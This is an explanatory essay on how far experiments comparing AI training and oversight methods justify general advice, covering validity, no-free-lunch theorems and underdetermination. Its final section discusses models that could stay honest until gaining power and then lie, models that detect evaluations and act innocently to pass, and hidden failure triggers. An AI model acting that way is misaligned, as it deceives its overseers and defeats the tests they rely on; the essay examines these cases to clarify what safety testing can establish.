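# Can experiments comparing AI training and oversight methods yield general guidance?

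## What a comparison of methods measures and what a recommendation claims

Companies that build AI systems first train a language model to predict text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it useful and safe, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or refuse to help with a crime. Developers can choose among many training methods, which change what the model does by changing the numbers inside it (its weights). They also choose among oversight methods, which people or other models use to check or grade an AI system's work. Researchers compare these methods by experiment, and people who read the results want advice on which to use or avoid. How far the experiments can support such advice depends on what a comparison measures and how much a recommendation adds to that.

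The most familiar training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes it in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. People first rank several of a model's answers, typically by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents direct preference optimisation as a one-stage alternative that trains on the preferences without a separate reward model. A developer with a stock of human rankings can therefore choose between the two methods by training the same model both ways and comparing the results.

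*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an oversight method for fact-checking. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant researched each sentence on the web, and the researchers varied how much of its work the raters could see. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw the assistant's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. Showing its reasoning and verdict as well brought no significant gain overall, because raters did better where the assistant was right and worse where it was wrong. Here the rater is the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is right, and the assistant's help is the method under test.

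### The effect of a method

Both kinds of experiment measure a treatment effect: the difference a method makes to an outcome, all else being equal. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define it for AI training as follows:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(no treatment) | ψ]

Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe: the model's architecture, its training data, the learning rate and everything else the developer controls. The treatment a is a change to that recipe, such as adding a round of RLHF. The outcome y is whatever the experimenter measures, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. E is the expected value, or the average over many runs, since two runs of the same recipe rarely give exactly the same result. The difference between the effects of two methods a and b on one recipe is E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(b) | ψ], because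 the untreated term cancels. The same formula applies to oversight if ψ stands for the whole arrangement, including who the judges are, which questions they judge and how much practice they have had.

The formula defines the effect of RLHF only for a given recipe, ψ. Experiments in mathematics training show how much a method's effect can depend on the recipe. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Researchers tried assigning the rewards at random, which should teach a model nothing. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on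 Qwen and Llama models and found the same difference between them. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for over half of them, compared with about 4% for a Llama model.

Memorised tests cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on freshly generated problems. The effect can also differ between two stages of one model's training. They compared a snapshot of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the end of its main pre-training with one taken after 5 billion further tokens (word fragments) of more selective data. They trained both snapshots on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times over. When the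 answers came from the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. A developer cannot always predict such differences from starting scores. Two snapshots that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when trained with rewards for correct answers instead of random ones.

### Four kinds of validity

Whether an experiment measures the τ that a developer cares about depends on four kinds of validity. König and colleagues take these from social science methodology and use them to assess cheaper substitutes for full-scale experiments.

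Statistical validity concerns whether a measured difference is more than noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building better training data, until they retrained one configuration with a new random seed and no other change. (In their set-up the seed fixes some starting values and the order of the data.) Three such runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe that they had been interpreting. The usual formula for the number of runs needed per method is

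n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference one hopes to detect. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real difference. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither. The σ in the formula has to be the spread between independent training runs, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses, and the error bar that papers usually print, for the luck of which test questions came up, is no substitute.

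Even that smaller source of noise can obscure a result. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested several small models whose makers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. On AIME'24, a mathematics test of 30 problems where one more right answer adds 3.3 points, the gains were no larger than the variation in the original model's scores across repeated runs.

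A difference between two methods can be repeatable and still be caused by something other than the methods, which is a failure of internal validity. For example, designers of new optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights, had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned every optimizer with equal care. Adjusting one setting, the learning rate, in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Repeating the earlier comparisons would have reproduced the large speedups, but much of the speedup came from poor tuning of AdamW.

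External validity means that an effect holds for other models, sizes, tasks and settings. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of raters, who by then had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and the fullest display, which included the assistant's verdict and confidence, made them significantly worse. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried other forms of help on questions from several fields, including splitting a question into parts and sending people only the parts where the AI was unsure. On the questions that were hardest for the AI, this method added 25 points on a test of long-text reading and 10 on a test of factual search, but nothing on any of three tests of spotting deception. The samples were small, so the figures are rough. Still, someone who had run only the reading test might have recommended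 the method for catching deceptive models, where it seems not to help.

The last kind, construct validity, concerns whether a study measures what the question is about. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, noticed that scoring programs tend to look for the answer inside a typeset box, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches a model to put it there. This can inflate the improvement in other subjects that researchers often credit to such training. On one science test, training raised a model's accuracy by 30.6 points when the scoring program read only the box, but by 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that also accepted answers stated in the text. Across four pairs of models, formatting accounted for 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics.

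A better scoring program fixes that fault, but it doesn't resolve Dung's objection that words like "harmless" and "helpful" carry value judgements. If the most helpful answers are often longer and more demanding than raters enjoy, a method that wins the raters' approval has made the model more pleasing, but whether it has made the model more helpful depends on what one counts as help. Two developers with different views of harm could accept every number in a study and still reasonably choose different methods.

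### From a result to a recommendation

Writers on AI methods slide easily between four claims:

1. Method A beat method B in this experiment.
2. A beats B under stated conditions.
3. A usually beats B.
4. A always beats B.

A report that only states a result needs statistical, internal and construct validity. It does not need external validity, because it covers only one recipe, ψ.

A claim with stated conditions covers a set of recipes defined by particular features. The features worth stating are moderators, which change the size or direction of a method's effect. For optimizers, the amount of training data relative to model size is a moderator. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon did best when this ratio was modest, but Kron and Soap overtook it at about eight times the standard ratio. This is a ranking inversion, a change of setting that reverses which method does better.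 "Muon is best" is therefore false without qualification, but adding the data ratio makes it conditional guidance, a recommendation that states the circumstances in which it holds. A conditional claim is stronger when its conditions are wider, so a broad one may be harder to establish than a vague "usually".

A claim that one method is "usually" better needs a defined population, such as the models in use or the tasks that developers face. An experiment on three sizes of one model is not a fair sample of either. A claim that the method is "always" better covers every possible recipe, so a single counterexample refutes it and no number of experiments could establish it.

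Findings about which method is better often hold in more settings than findings about how much better it is. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares several studies of Muon's family of optimizers and concludes that their benefit persists across diverse regimes, but that its size depends heavily on the protocol. The size sometimes determines whether a method is worth using. Wen and colleagues measured a saving in training data of 1.4 times for their smallest models but only 1.1 times for their largest. These optimizers also need extra computation at each step, which good engineering keeps below 10%. An overhead close to 10% would cancel the saving on the largest models.

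A developer deciding whether to act on a comparison of methods faces a problem that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) described in medicine, in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*. Even a well-run randomised controlled trial shows only that a treatment works somewhere, while a doctor or a health ministry needs to know that it will work for them. To conclude that it will, they need evidence that the treatment reliably promotes the outcome across a range of circumstances, as magnets reliably attract metal. They also need to know that the local situation supplies the helping factors and contains nothing that overwhelms the effect. Cartwright argues that the common advice to look for settings similar to the trial is hard to follow, since people run trials because they do not know all the factors that matter. The two OLMo snapshots illustrate this difficulty,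 because their scores were equal but their prospects were not.

Knowing why a method works is more useful here than noticing a resemblance between cases. Lyu's explanation is that training moves answers into the box. If so, the illusory gain from format should shrink when the untrained model already uses the box. The share of the gain due to format fell from 86% to 79% when the prompt asked for a box, and to almost nothing for a larger model that boxed its answers on request before any such training.

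So a developer doesn't need a recommendation that always holds. They can act on one that holds under specific conditions, as long as they can check whether their system meets them. If checking is impossible or would be more trouble than a wrong choice, a recommendation that usually holds will serve as a default, provided the developer's situation is typical.

### Choosing a method and certifying a system

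A developer can choose between two methods by comparing their results. Certifying that a system is safe is a different task, because it means claiming that the finished system will do serious harm no more often than some agreed limit, in all the situations it will meet. If one training method leaves a model complying with 2% of dangerous requests and another leaves it complying with 4%, the developer has a good reason to prefer the first method but no reason yet to call either model safe.

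Comparisons also tolerate poor instruments better. If a test overlooks some failures, both scores are wrong, but the part of the error that they share disappears in the subtraction:

measured difference = true difference + (error for A − error for B)

This protection fails when a method changes what the test can detect. The program that read only boxed answers missed many more right answers from the untrained model than from the trained one, which added 20.8 points to a difference of 9.8. A training method that taught a model to behave well only when it detected signs of a test would distort a safety comparison in the same way, with worse consequences.

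A certificate rests on a single score, so it keeps the measurement error that would cancel if one method's score were subtracted from another's. It also depends on rare events. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures per million requests. Even that calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. A developer who lacks the evidence for a certificate can withhold the system, but training any system requires choosing a method, and even modest evidence about which method is better improves on a guess. It therefore matters whether an objection to general guidance applies to comparisons or only to certificates.

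Three such objections dominate the debate. The first is that no method can be better in general, because the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The second, underdetermination, is that any finite set of tests fits several incompatible hypotheses about what a model has learned, some of which predict bad behaviour later. The third is that experiments score current models on current benchmarks, while the most important guidance concerns the real-world behaviour of much stronger systems.

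## The argument that no learning method is better than another in general

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning from examples. A learner here is any fixed procedure that takes labelled examples and returns predictions for other cases. RLHF fits this description, with human rankings as its examples. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner's good performance in some situations is offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that for any two learners, as many situations favour one as favour the other, if each situation is weighted by the size of the advantage. If these results ruled out general advice, they would rule out comparisons of methods as well as safety certificates.

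### An example with four inputs

Suppose that only four inputs exist, A, B, C and D, and that each has a correct label, yes or no. A learner finds out that A and B are both "yes" and has to predict C and D. The majority learner predicts whichever label has been more common so far, so it answers yes twice. The minority learner predicts the rarer label and answers no twice. Four completions fit what they have seen:

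| True labels of C and D | Majority learner, right out of 2 | Minority learner, right out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average one right out of two, as tossing a coin would. A learner that answered yes for C and no for D would score 1, 2, 0 and 1, which gives the same average. Cleverer schemes do no better, because half of the completions label C "yes" and half label it "no", whatever the labels of A and B, and the same goes for D. With N possible inputs, of which the learner has seen m, there are 2^(N−m) completions, and on each unseen input half of them agree with any given prediction. So for every learner L,

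average over all f of (error rate of L on unseen inputs) = 1/2

where f is the target function, the true assignment of labels to inputs. The theorem leaves out the inputs already seen, since a learner could get those right by memorising them. It also scores each prediction as simply right or wrong, and the result can fail under other ways of scoring.

### From learners to advice about methods

The same table can represent a researcher's comparison of two training methods. Let A, B, C and D be four settings, each a combination of model and task, and let "yes" mean that method 1 beats method 2 in that setting. The researcher has tested both methods in A and B, and method 1 won both times. If the researcher then recommends method 1 for C and D, that is the same prediction the majority learner makes. Averaged over all four possible completions of the table, recommending method 2 would be right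 just as often.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) makes this argument with two imaginary professors, Smith and Jones, who each supply an algorithm for any problem they receive. Smith's algorithms have usually done better so far. Yet Jones does better from now on in as many possible universes as Smith does, even if Jones always supplies a random search.

The argument also covers procedures for choosing among learning methods, because such a procedure is itself a learning method, so choosing more carefully would not help. The standard procedure, cross-validation, trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Wolpert shows that, over all possible target functions, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. *The frame problem in quantitative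 practice* (2026) extends the point beyond machine learning, arguing that any procedure for choosing among procedures needs the same kind of defence as the procedures themselves.

The worry dates back to at least the eighteenth century, when the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have. Logic does not, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience does not either, because arguing that such inferences will work because they have worked so far relies on the same kind of inference. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, recalls the philosopher Wesley Salmon's observation that the opposite policy, always expecting the past to reverse, could be defended in the same way, since its failures so far would imply, by its own rule, that it will now succeed.

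Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, see the theorems as a version of Hume's point about logic. Nobody can prove by mathematics alone that one learner will do better than another, but the theorems do not settle whether anyone has good reason to believe it.

### The average over all possible worlds

Concluding that two methods can be expected to perform equally well requires treating all target functions as equally likely, and almost all of these functions are noise. With 20 yes/no features, there are about a million possible inputs (2^20 = 1,048,576) and 2^1,048,576 ways to label them. Fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these labellings can be described in under a million bits. The rest can be shortened by less than 5%, which makes them almost as hard to compress as a list of coin tosses.

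Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept the theorem but argue that its uniform average of performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, where nobody could learn anything. Even if method 1 had won all of a thousand comparisons there, its chance of winning the next would still be one half. Anyone who runs an experiment already believes that past results are evidence about future ones. The uniform average also doesn't fairly represent complete ignorance, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that it does.

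Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He replies to critics who say the world is not uniform that they must also say how it departs from uniformity, because some departures favour learner A and others favour learner B. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, adds that A and B again perform equally if one averages over all possible probability distributions on target functions. But by symmetry that average gives every target function the same total weight, so, as Schurz objects, it makes the uniform assumption again, this time about distributions. Wolpert also cites statistical physics, which starts from a uniform distribution over patterns. This is the best case for taking uniformity seriously, but it is limited because physicists conclude from experiments that the assumption holds for particular systems.

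A weaker theorem, which needs no averaging, is that no learner succeeds everywhere that some learner could. For any learner that predicts the next item in a sequence of yeses and noes, one can build a sequence in which each item is the opposite of its prediction. The learner is wrong at every step, while another learner, made for that sequence, is right at every step. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves a family of such results, and some of them count against the idea that all learners are equal. Suppose a learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. One can then improve on any learner by building a new one that predicts the sequence that defeats the original for as long as the data match, and copies the original from the first mismatch onwards. The new learner succeeds everywhere the old one did and in one more case. No learner is therefore best by this standard,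 but some learners are unconditionally better than others.

### Local facts in place of a universal rule

If every learner needs some assumption about the world, a single assumption might still suit every problem worth solving. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes a preference for patterns that a short computer program can generate. Wolpert replies that this simply adopts one particular distribution over problems. What counts as short also depends on the programming language. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves that changing the language can put any finite set of hypotheses in any order of simplicity.

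Hume, too, thought that all inference from experience depends on one principle, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up, considers this a logical error. Every such inference needs an assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not mean that everyone has the same mother.

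The philosopher John Norton defends a view of this kind, the material theory of induction, which holds that every good inductive inference rests on local facts about its subject and that no universal rule of induction exists. For example, one careful measurement of the density of pure gold supports a conclusion about all pure gold, while one dog's weight is little evidence about the weight of dogs in general. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is stronger because samples of an element are alike in density, whereas dogs vary in weight. Similarly, how far the gains from random rewards on one Qwen model carry over to another model depends on facts about the two models' earlier training, and those facts can't be derived from a general rule about sample sizes.

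Norton's theory leads to a regress, because people also learn the local facts from experience and so need further facts to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that he can escape this. He also rejects every formal scheme of induction, which fits poorly with machine learning, where people apply the same few procedures in many fields.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep both the local assumptions and the general procedures. They observe that the theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, while many standard learning methods also take a model, meaning a set of candidate rules or some other statement of what the user assumes. In Bayesian learning, for instance, the method has no output until the user supplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers. Someone who believes the prior must also expect the Bayesian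 predictions to have the lowest error. It therefore makes sense to ask only whether such a method does well relative to the model it receives, not whether it suits the world in general.

Often there is a proof that it does. Empirical risk minimisation takes a set F of candidate rules and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on n training examples. Its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

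√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of rules. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. A perverse method that picks the rule with the most mistakes comes equally close to the worst rule in F. Given the same F, there is an obvious reason to prefer the method that minimises mistakes.

The corresponding result for cross-validation applies directly to comparisons of training methods. In the simplest form of cross-validation, a researcher trains m candidate methods on half of n examples, tests them on the other half and keeps the one with the lowest error. The expected error of the chosen method is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best candidate, which is 4.8 percentage points for ten methods and 1,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method with the highest test error, ends up near the worst candidate.

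These guarantees are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If labels were random, practically every rule in a modest set F would be wrong about half the time, so the best rule would hardly differ from the worst and the guarantees would be useless. They are useful when F contains a rule that fits the world, which a user assumes when choosing F.

Wolpert objects that such proofs hold the unknown truth fixed and average over the data sets that might have turned up, whereas a researcher has one data set and wants to know the truth. Inferring the truth from the data requires an assumption about which truths are likely. He is right about the logic, so the bound alone doesn't give a researcher the probability that the winner of a particular comparison is the better method. But a procedure that seldom misleads its users is still preferable to one that usually does.

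A more serious limit for advice about methods is that the proofs require the examples to be independent draws from the same source as later cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that minimising past mistakes presupposes that the past is a fair guide, but they argue that this presupposition enters with the same-source condition, when someone sets up the problem and before anyone picks a method. The condition fails easily, as it did when the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice.

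Deep learning is also hard to fit into this account, because a neural network's learning method is hard to separate from its assumptions. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, grants that the standard theory seems unable to explain why such networks do well on new cases. Nobody can usefully list the rules that RLHF selects from, so the bound for F helps a developer little. The bound for cross-validation still applies, because it depends only on the number of candidate methods and the number of examples. A developer can therefore find out that one method does better than another on cases from a given source without understanding the bias of either, but applying the finding to a different source requires a further assumption.

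### Following the best track record

Schurz wants a justification that assumes nothing about the world. Since no one can prove that any method will succeed, he settles for proving that one strategy is the best available. He calls it meta-induction, because it applies induction to methods instead of events. The meta-inductivist watches how well every accessible method of prediction has done and predicts a weighted average of their predictions, with more weight on those with better records. Simply copying the current leader is unsafe, because a rival could predict well until someone copies it and then deliberately fail. With suitable weights, Schurz reports, the following holds for every possible sequence of events:

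best method's success rate − meta-inductivist's success rate ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n)

Here m is the number of methods, n is the number of predictions so far, and success ranges from 0 to 1. With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 2.7 after 10,000.

Methods that extrapolate from the past have so far beaten guesswork and prophecy, so a meta-inductivist, who follows the methods with the best record, should keep favouring them. Schurz argues that this escapes Hume's circle because the policy of following the record rests on a mathematical proof, not on its own past success.

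Two strategies can have the same average result over all worlds even if one does very well in a few orderly worlds and slightly worse than the other in many chaotic ones. Schurz considers this a good reason to choose the first strategy. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but replies that conventional Bayesian decision theory, under which only the expected result matters, gives no such reason.

Meta-induction also has practical limits. It can draw only on methods whose predictions and records the user can see, so if all of them are bad, it will be bad too. Sterkenburg objected in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that people keep inventing new methods, so the argument has to work for a growing pool. Schurz cites a proof that covers this case, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

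A greater problem for AI developers is that meta-induction guarantees little in the short run. After ten choices between two training methods, a developer is guaranteed only to come within 47 points of the better one, and even that assumes they learn each time how the rejected method would have done. Wolpert makes a similar complaint about science, where people consider few theories at once and seldom switch. Meta-induction suits a weather forecaster, who gets a result every day, much better than a company that trains a large model a few times a year.

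### Stating and checking the assumptions

If the no-free-lunch argument ruled out general advice about AI methods, it would also rule out the advice that antibiotics treat bacterial infections better than bloodletting does. It would equally undercut the sceptical prediction that the next result will fail to carry over because past results did, since that is also an inference from past to future. Wolpert himself observes that scientists dispute nearly every other bias, including the preference for simple theories, but that nobody disputes the assumption behind tests on hidden data, even though nobody has stated it mathematically.

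The theorems show that an experiment supports advice only together with an assumption about the settings in which people will follow the advice, but they don't help us find the right assumption. In *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, Harris regrets that Schaffer's law does not describe when a particular learner has the advantage.

Developers can check some of these assumptions with very little effort. For instance, advice to use the optimizer Muon depends on the ratio of training data to model size, which a developer knows before training starts. Checking other assumptions requires a small trial of both methods on cases from the new setting, which restores the same-source condition that the proofs require. The hardest assumptions to check are about cases that do not exist yet.

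It also helps to allow that assumptions may be wrong. Muhlstein points out that a learner which gives a possibility zero probability can never discover from data that this was a mistake. A researcher who recommends an oversight method without mentioning that the judges were beginners in effect rules out the possibility that practice matters. If the researcher does mention it, a developer with experienced judges knows to test the method with them first.

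## The argument that no test can show what a model has learned

A developer wants to know what rule a model will follow outside a test, but many different rules can produce the same test answers. This is the problem of underdetermination. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) concludes from this problem that developers can never show that a language model has learned to behave as they intended. The article summarises his longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which draws on puzzles by the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke.

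### Grue, quus and truth until a certain date

Goodman's puzzle, from 1955, is about which patterns to extend into the future. Every emerald that people have examined so far is green. If "grue" means green before some future time t and blue after it, those emeralds are all grue too. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two generalisations imply different colours for every emerald after t.

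As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected as more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a time, since complexity depends on the language. For someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green after it), "green" is the word that needs a time in its definition. Goodman eventually settled on entrenchment, the view that people should extend "green" to new cases because they have long relied on it in classifying things and justifying beliefs. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he conceded that this habit might be a historical accident. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that entrenchment is not an adequate solution either.

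Kripke's puzzle is about what a person means. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past answers fit both addition and "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asked what fact about this person makes it true that they meant addition. One proposal is that they have a disposition to add. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which applies the puzzle to tests of language models, replies that the same question applies to the disposition, because nobody knows whether it is for addition or for quus. Kripke's own answer was that a community settles what counts as correct by continually correcting its members, and *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly traces meaning to social conventions. A benchmark doesn't give a model this continuing correction, because it is a fixed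 record of judgements about a fixed set of cases.

Developers can mostly set Kripke's question aside, because they need to predict a model's answer to 68 + 57 rather than settle what the plus sign means. The model's weights and the prompt already determine that answer or its probability. Goodman's question remains, because nobody can try every prompt.

Arvan applies the puzzles to language models in four steps:

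1. People can give a model an unlimited variety of prompts and put it in an unlimited variety of situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions.
2. Researchers can observe the model in only a tiny fraction of those situations. For instance, no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity.
3. For every well-behaved function that fits the observations, infinitely many badly behaved functions fit them equally well.
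4. Researchers therefore cannot tell which kind of function a model has learned until it misbehaves, when it may be too late to stop it.

Arvan's example compares a model that tells humans the truth with one that tells them the truth until it gains power over them, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. In the *AI & Society* paper, Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect, because the misaligned functions vastly outnumber the aligned ones.

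### A theorem about tests that a model can recognise

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, proves a more limited result, for models whose behaviour may depend on signs that they are in a test. It rests on four definitions:

- An evaluation regime, E, is a finite testing procedure. It has a set H_E of interaction histories, which are the sequences of inputs and responses that can occur in the test.
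- An alignment hypothesis, θ (theta), specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction, inside the test and outside it. Θ is the set of all the hypotheses under consideration.
- Evaluation awareness means that the model's behaviour depends on some information, Z(E), that correlates with the evaluation regime. A typical format or opening instruction is enough, and the model need not recognise it as the sign of a test.
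- The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that would produce the same test data, with the same probabilities, as some acceptable hypothesis.

In symbols, if Θ_ref is the set of acceptable hypotheses and P_θ(D) is the probability of obtaining test data D from a model that fits θ, the indistinguishability set is

I(E, Θ_ref) = {θ in Θ : for some θ′ in Θ_ref, P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D}

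The theorem applies when Θ contains two hypotheses that prescribe the same behaviour in every history in H_E but different behaviour in some histories outside it. No test in regime E can distinguish them, because both give every possible set of test data the same probability, so any rule for reading the data will pass both equally often. Stronger tests may shrink the indistinguishability set, but under these conditions they cannot reduce it to a single hypothesis.

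Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result by simulating two agents in a simple grid world. One behaved robustly, and the other relied on a cue that was always present during the test. In 100,000 test episodes each, the robust agent failed 9 times and the other 8 times. When the cue was sometimes absent, as it might be in real use, the robust agent's failure rate was 0.024% and the other's was 48%.

The theorem's three stated assumptions are that the tests cover only part of the possible interactions, that alignment is a property of θ and not just of observed behaviour, and that the model is complex enough to behave differently in different contexts. It also needs Θ to contain a badly behaved hypothesis that matches the well-behaved one throughout the test, which Santos-Grueiro does not claim for every way of representing alignment. The proof works for any two hypotheses that agree throughout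 the test, so it does not rely on evaluation awareness, but evaluation awareness is one reason a real model might behave worse outside the test. There is evidence that it occurs. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, which found that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and act innocently to pass.

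Santos-Grueiro denies that the theorem makes tests useless or that good behaviour in a test implies deception. Tests can still expose failures and rule out hypotheses, and an earlier version of the paper lists comparing systems under controlled conditions as another use. The error is to treat a pass as proof of how the model behaves everywhere. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) objects to the same inference.

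How much testing a hidden failure can survive depends on how often its trigger, the condition that sets it off, comes up. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that if the trigger appears in a fraction ε of randomly chosen test cases, a tester who wants to meet it at least once with probability 1 − η needs

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

cases. For a trigger that appears once in 100,000 cases, a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. The manufacturer can fix this by testing in snow, because it knows that snow matters. If nobody knows what the trigger is, choosing test cases cleverly may not help much. But Srivastava also proves that a trigger scattered at random among the possible inputs is, on average, just as rare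 in use as in testing. A failure can be rare in tests and common in use only if something links its trigger to real use, as the buyer's location does for snow.

### How probable training makes such functions

Bayes' rule shows what successful tests can and cannot do. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | H₁) / P(result | H₂)

If both hypotheses predict the same result, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were. Suppose that a model gives honest answers in 200 independent tests. A model that is dishonest in 5% of ordinary cases would manage this with a probability of only 0.95^200, or 0.0035%. A model that is always honest would certainly manage it, and so would one that is honest until some untested condition holds. The table shows how the results should change the beliefs of an optimist and a pessimist who consider only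 these three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Optimist, before | Optimist, after | Pessimist, before | Pessimist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 50% | 98% | 10% | 20% |
| Honest until an untested condition holds | 1% | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Dishonest in 5% of ordinary cases | 49% | under 0.01% | 50% | under 0.01% |

The tests let both the optimist and the pessimist dismiss the openly dishonest model. But the optimist still thinks constant honesty is 50 times as likely as conditional honesty, and the pessimist still thinks it is a quarter as likely. So Arvan is right that the tests don't decide between constant and conditional honesty, but that doesn't rule out deciding between them in some other way.

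Counting the functions cannot decide the matter either, because the number of rules does not determine their total probability. Someone could assign a probability of 0.5% to the rule "honest until tomorrow", 0.25% to "honest until the day after", and so on forever, halving the figure each day, and the total would be 1%. Nobody could give every date the same probability, because any positive figure, repeated forever, would add up to more than 100%. Some dates must therefore be less probable than others.

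*Counting arguments in AI safety* notes that this kind of reasoning holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and training may supply such a reason. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that far more functions memorise the training data and fail on new cases than capture the pattern, yet trained networks usually learn the pattern. Critics reply that engineers worked for years to prevent such failures, whereas nobody yet has comparable experience in preventing deception. That is a fair reply, but it means the answer depends on the training, not on how many functions there are of each kind. Treating all functions as equally likely would also repeat the mistake of using the no-free-lunch theorems as advice about real problems.

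Goodman's point about language has less force here for the same reason. A neural network's architecture and training process favour some functions over others, regardless of whether people find "green" or "grue" simpler. Experiments can investigate which functions they favour.

A model is unlikely to learn to start lying after an arbitrary date. Training strengthens whatever improves the model's results on the training examples. A mechanism for lying only after a certain date would not improve results before then, so the model would have to acquire it by accident or as a by-product of something else. A language model also has no internal clock and learns the date from its input, so a tester can supply a later date.

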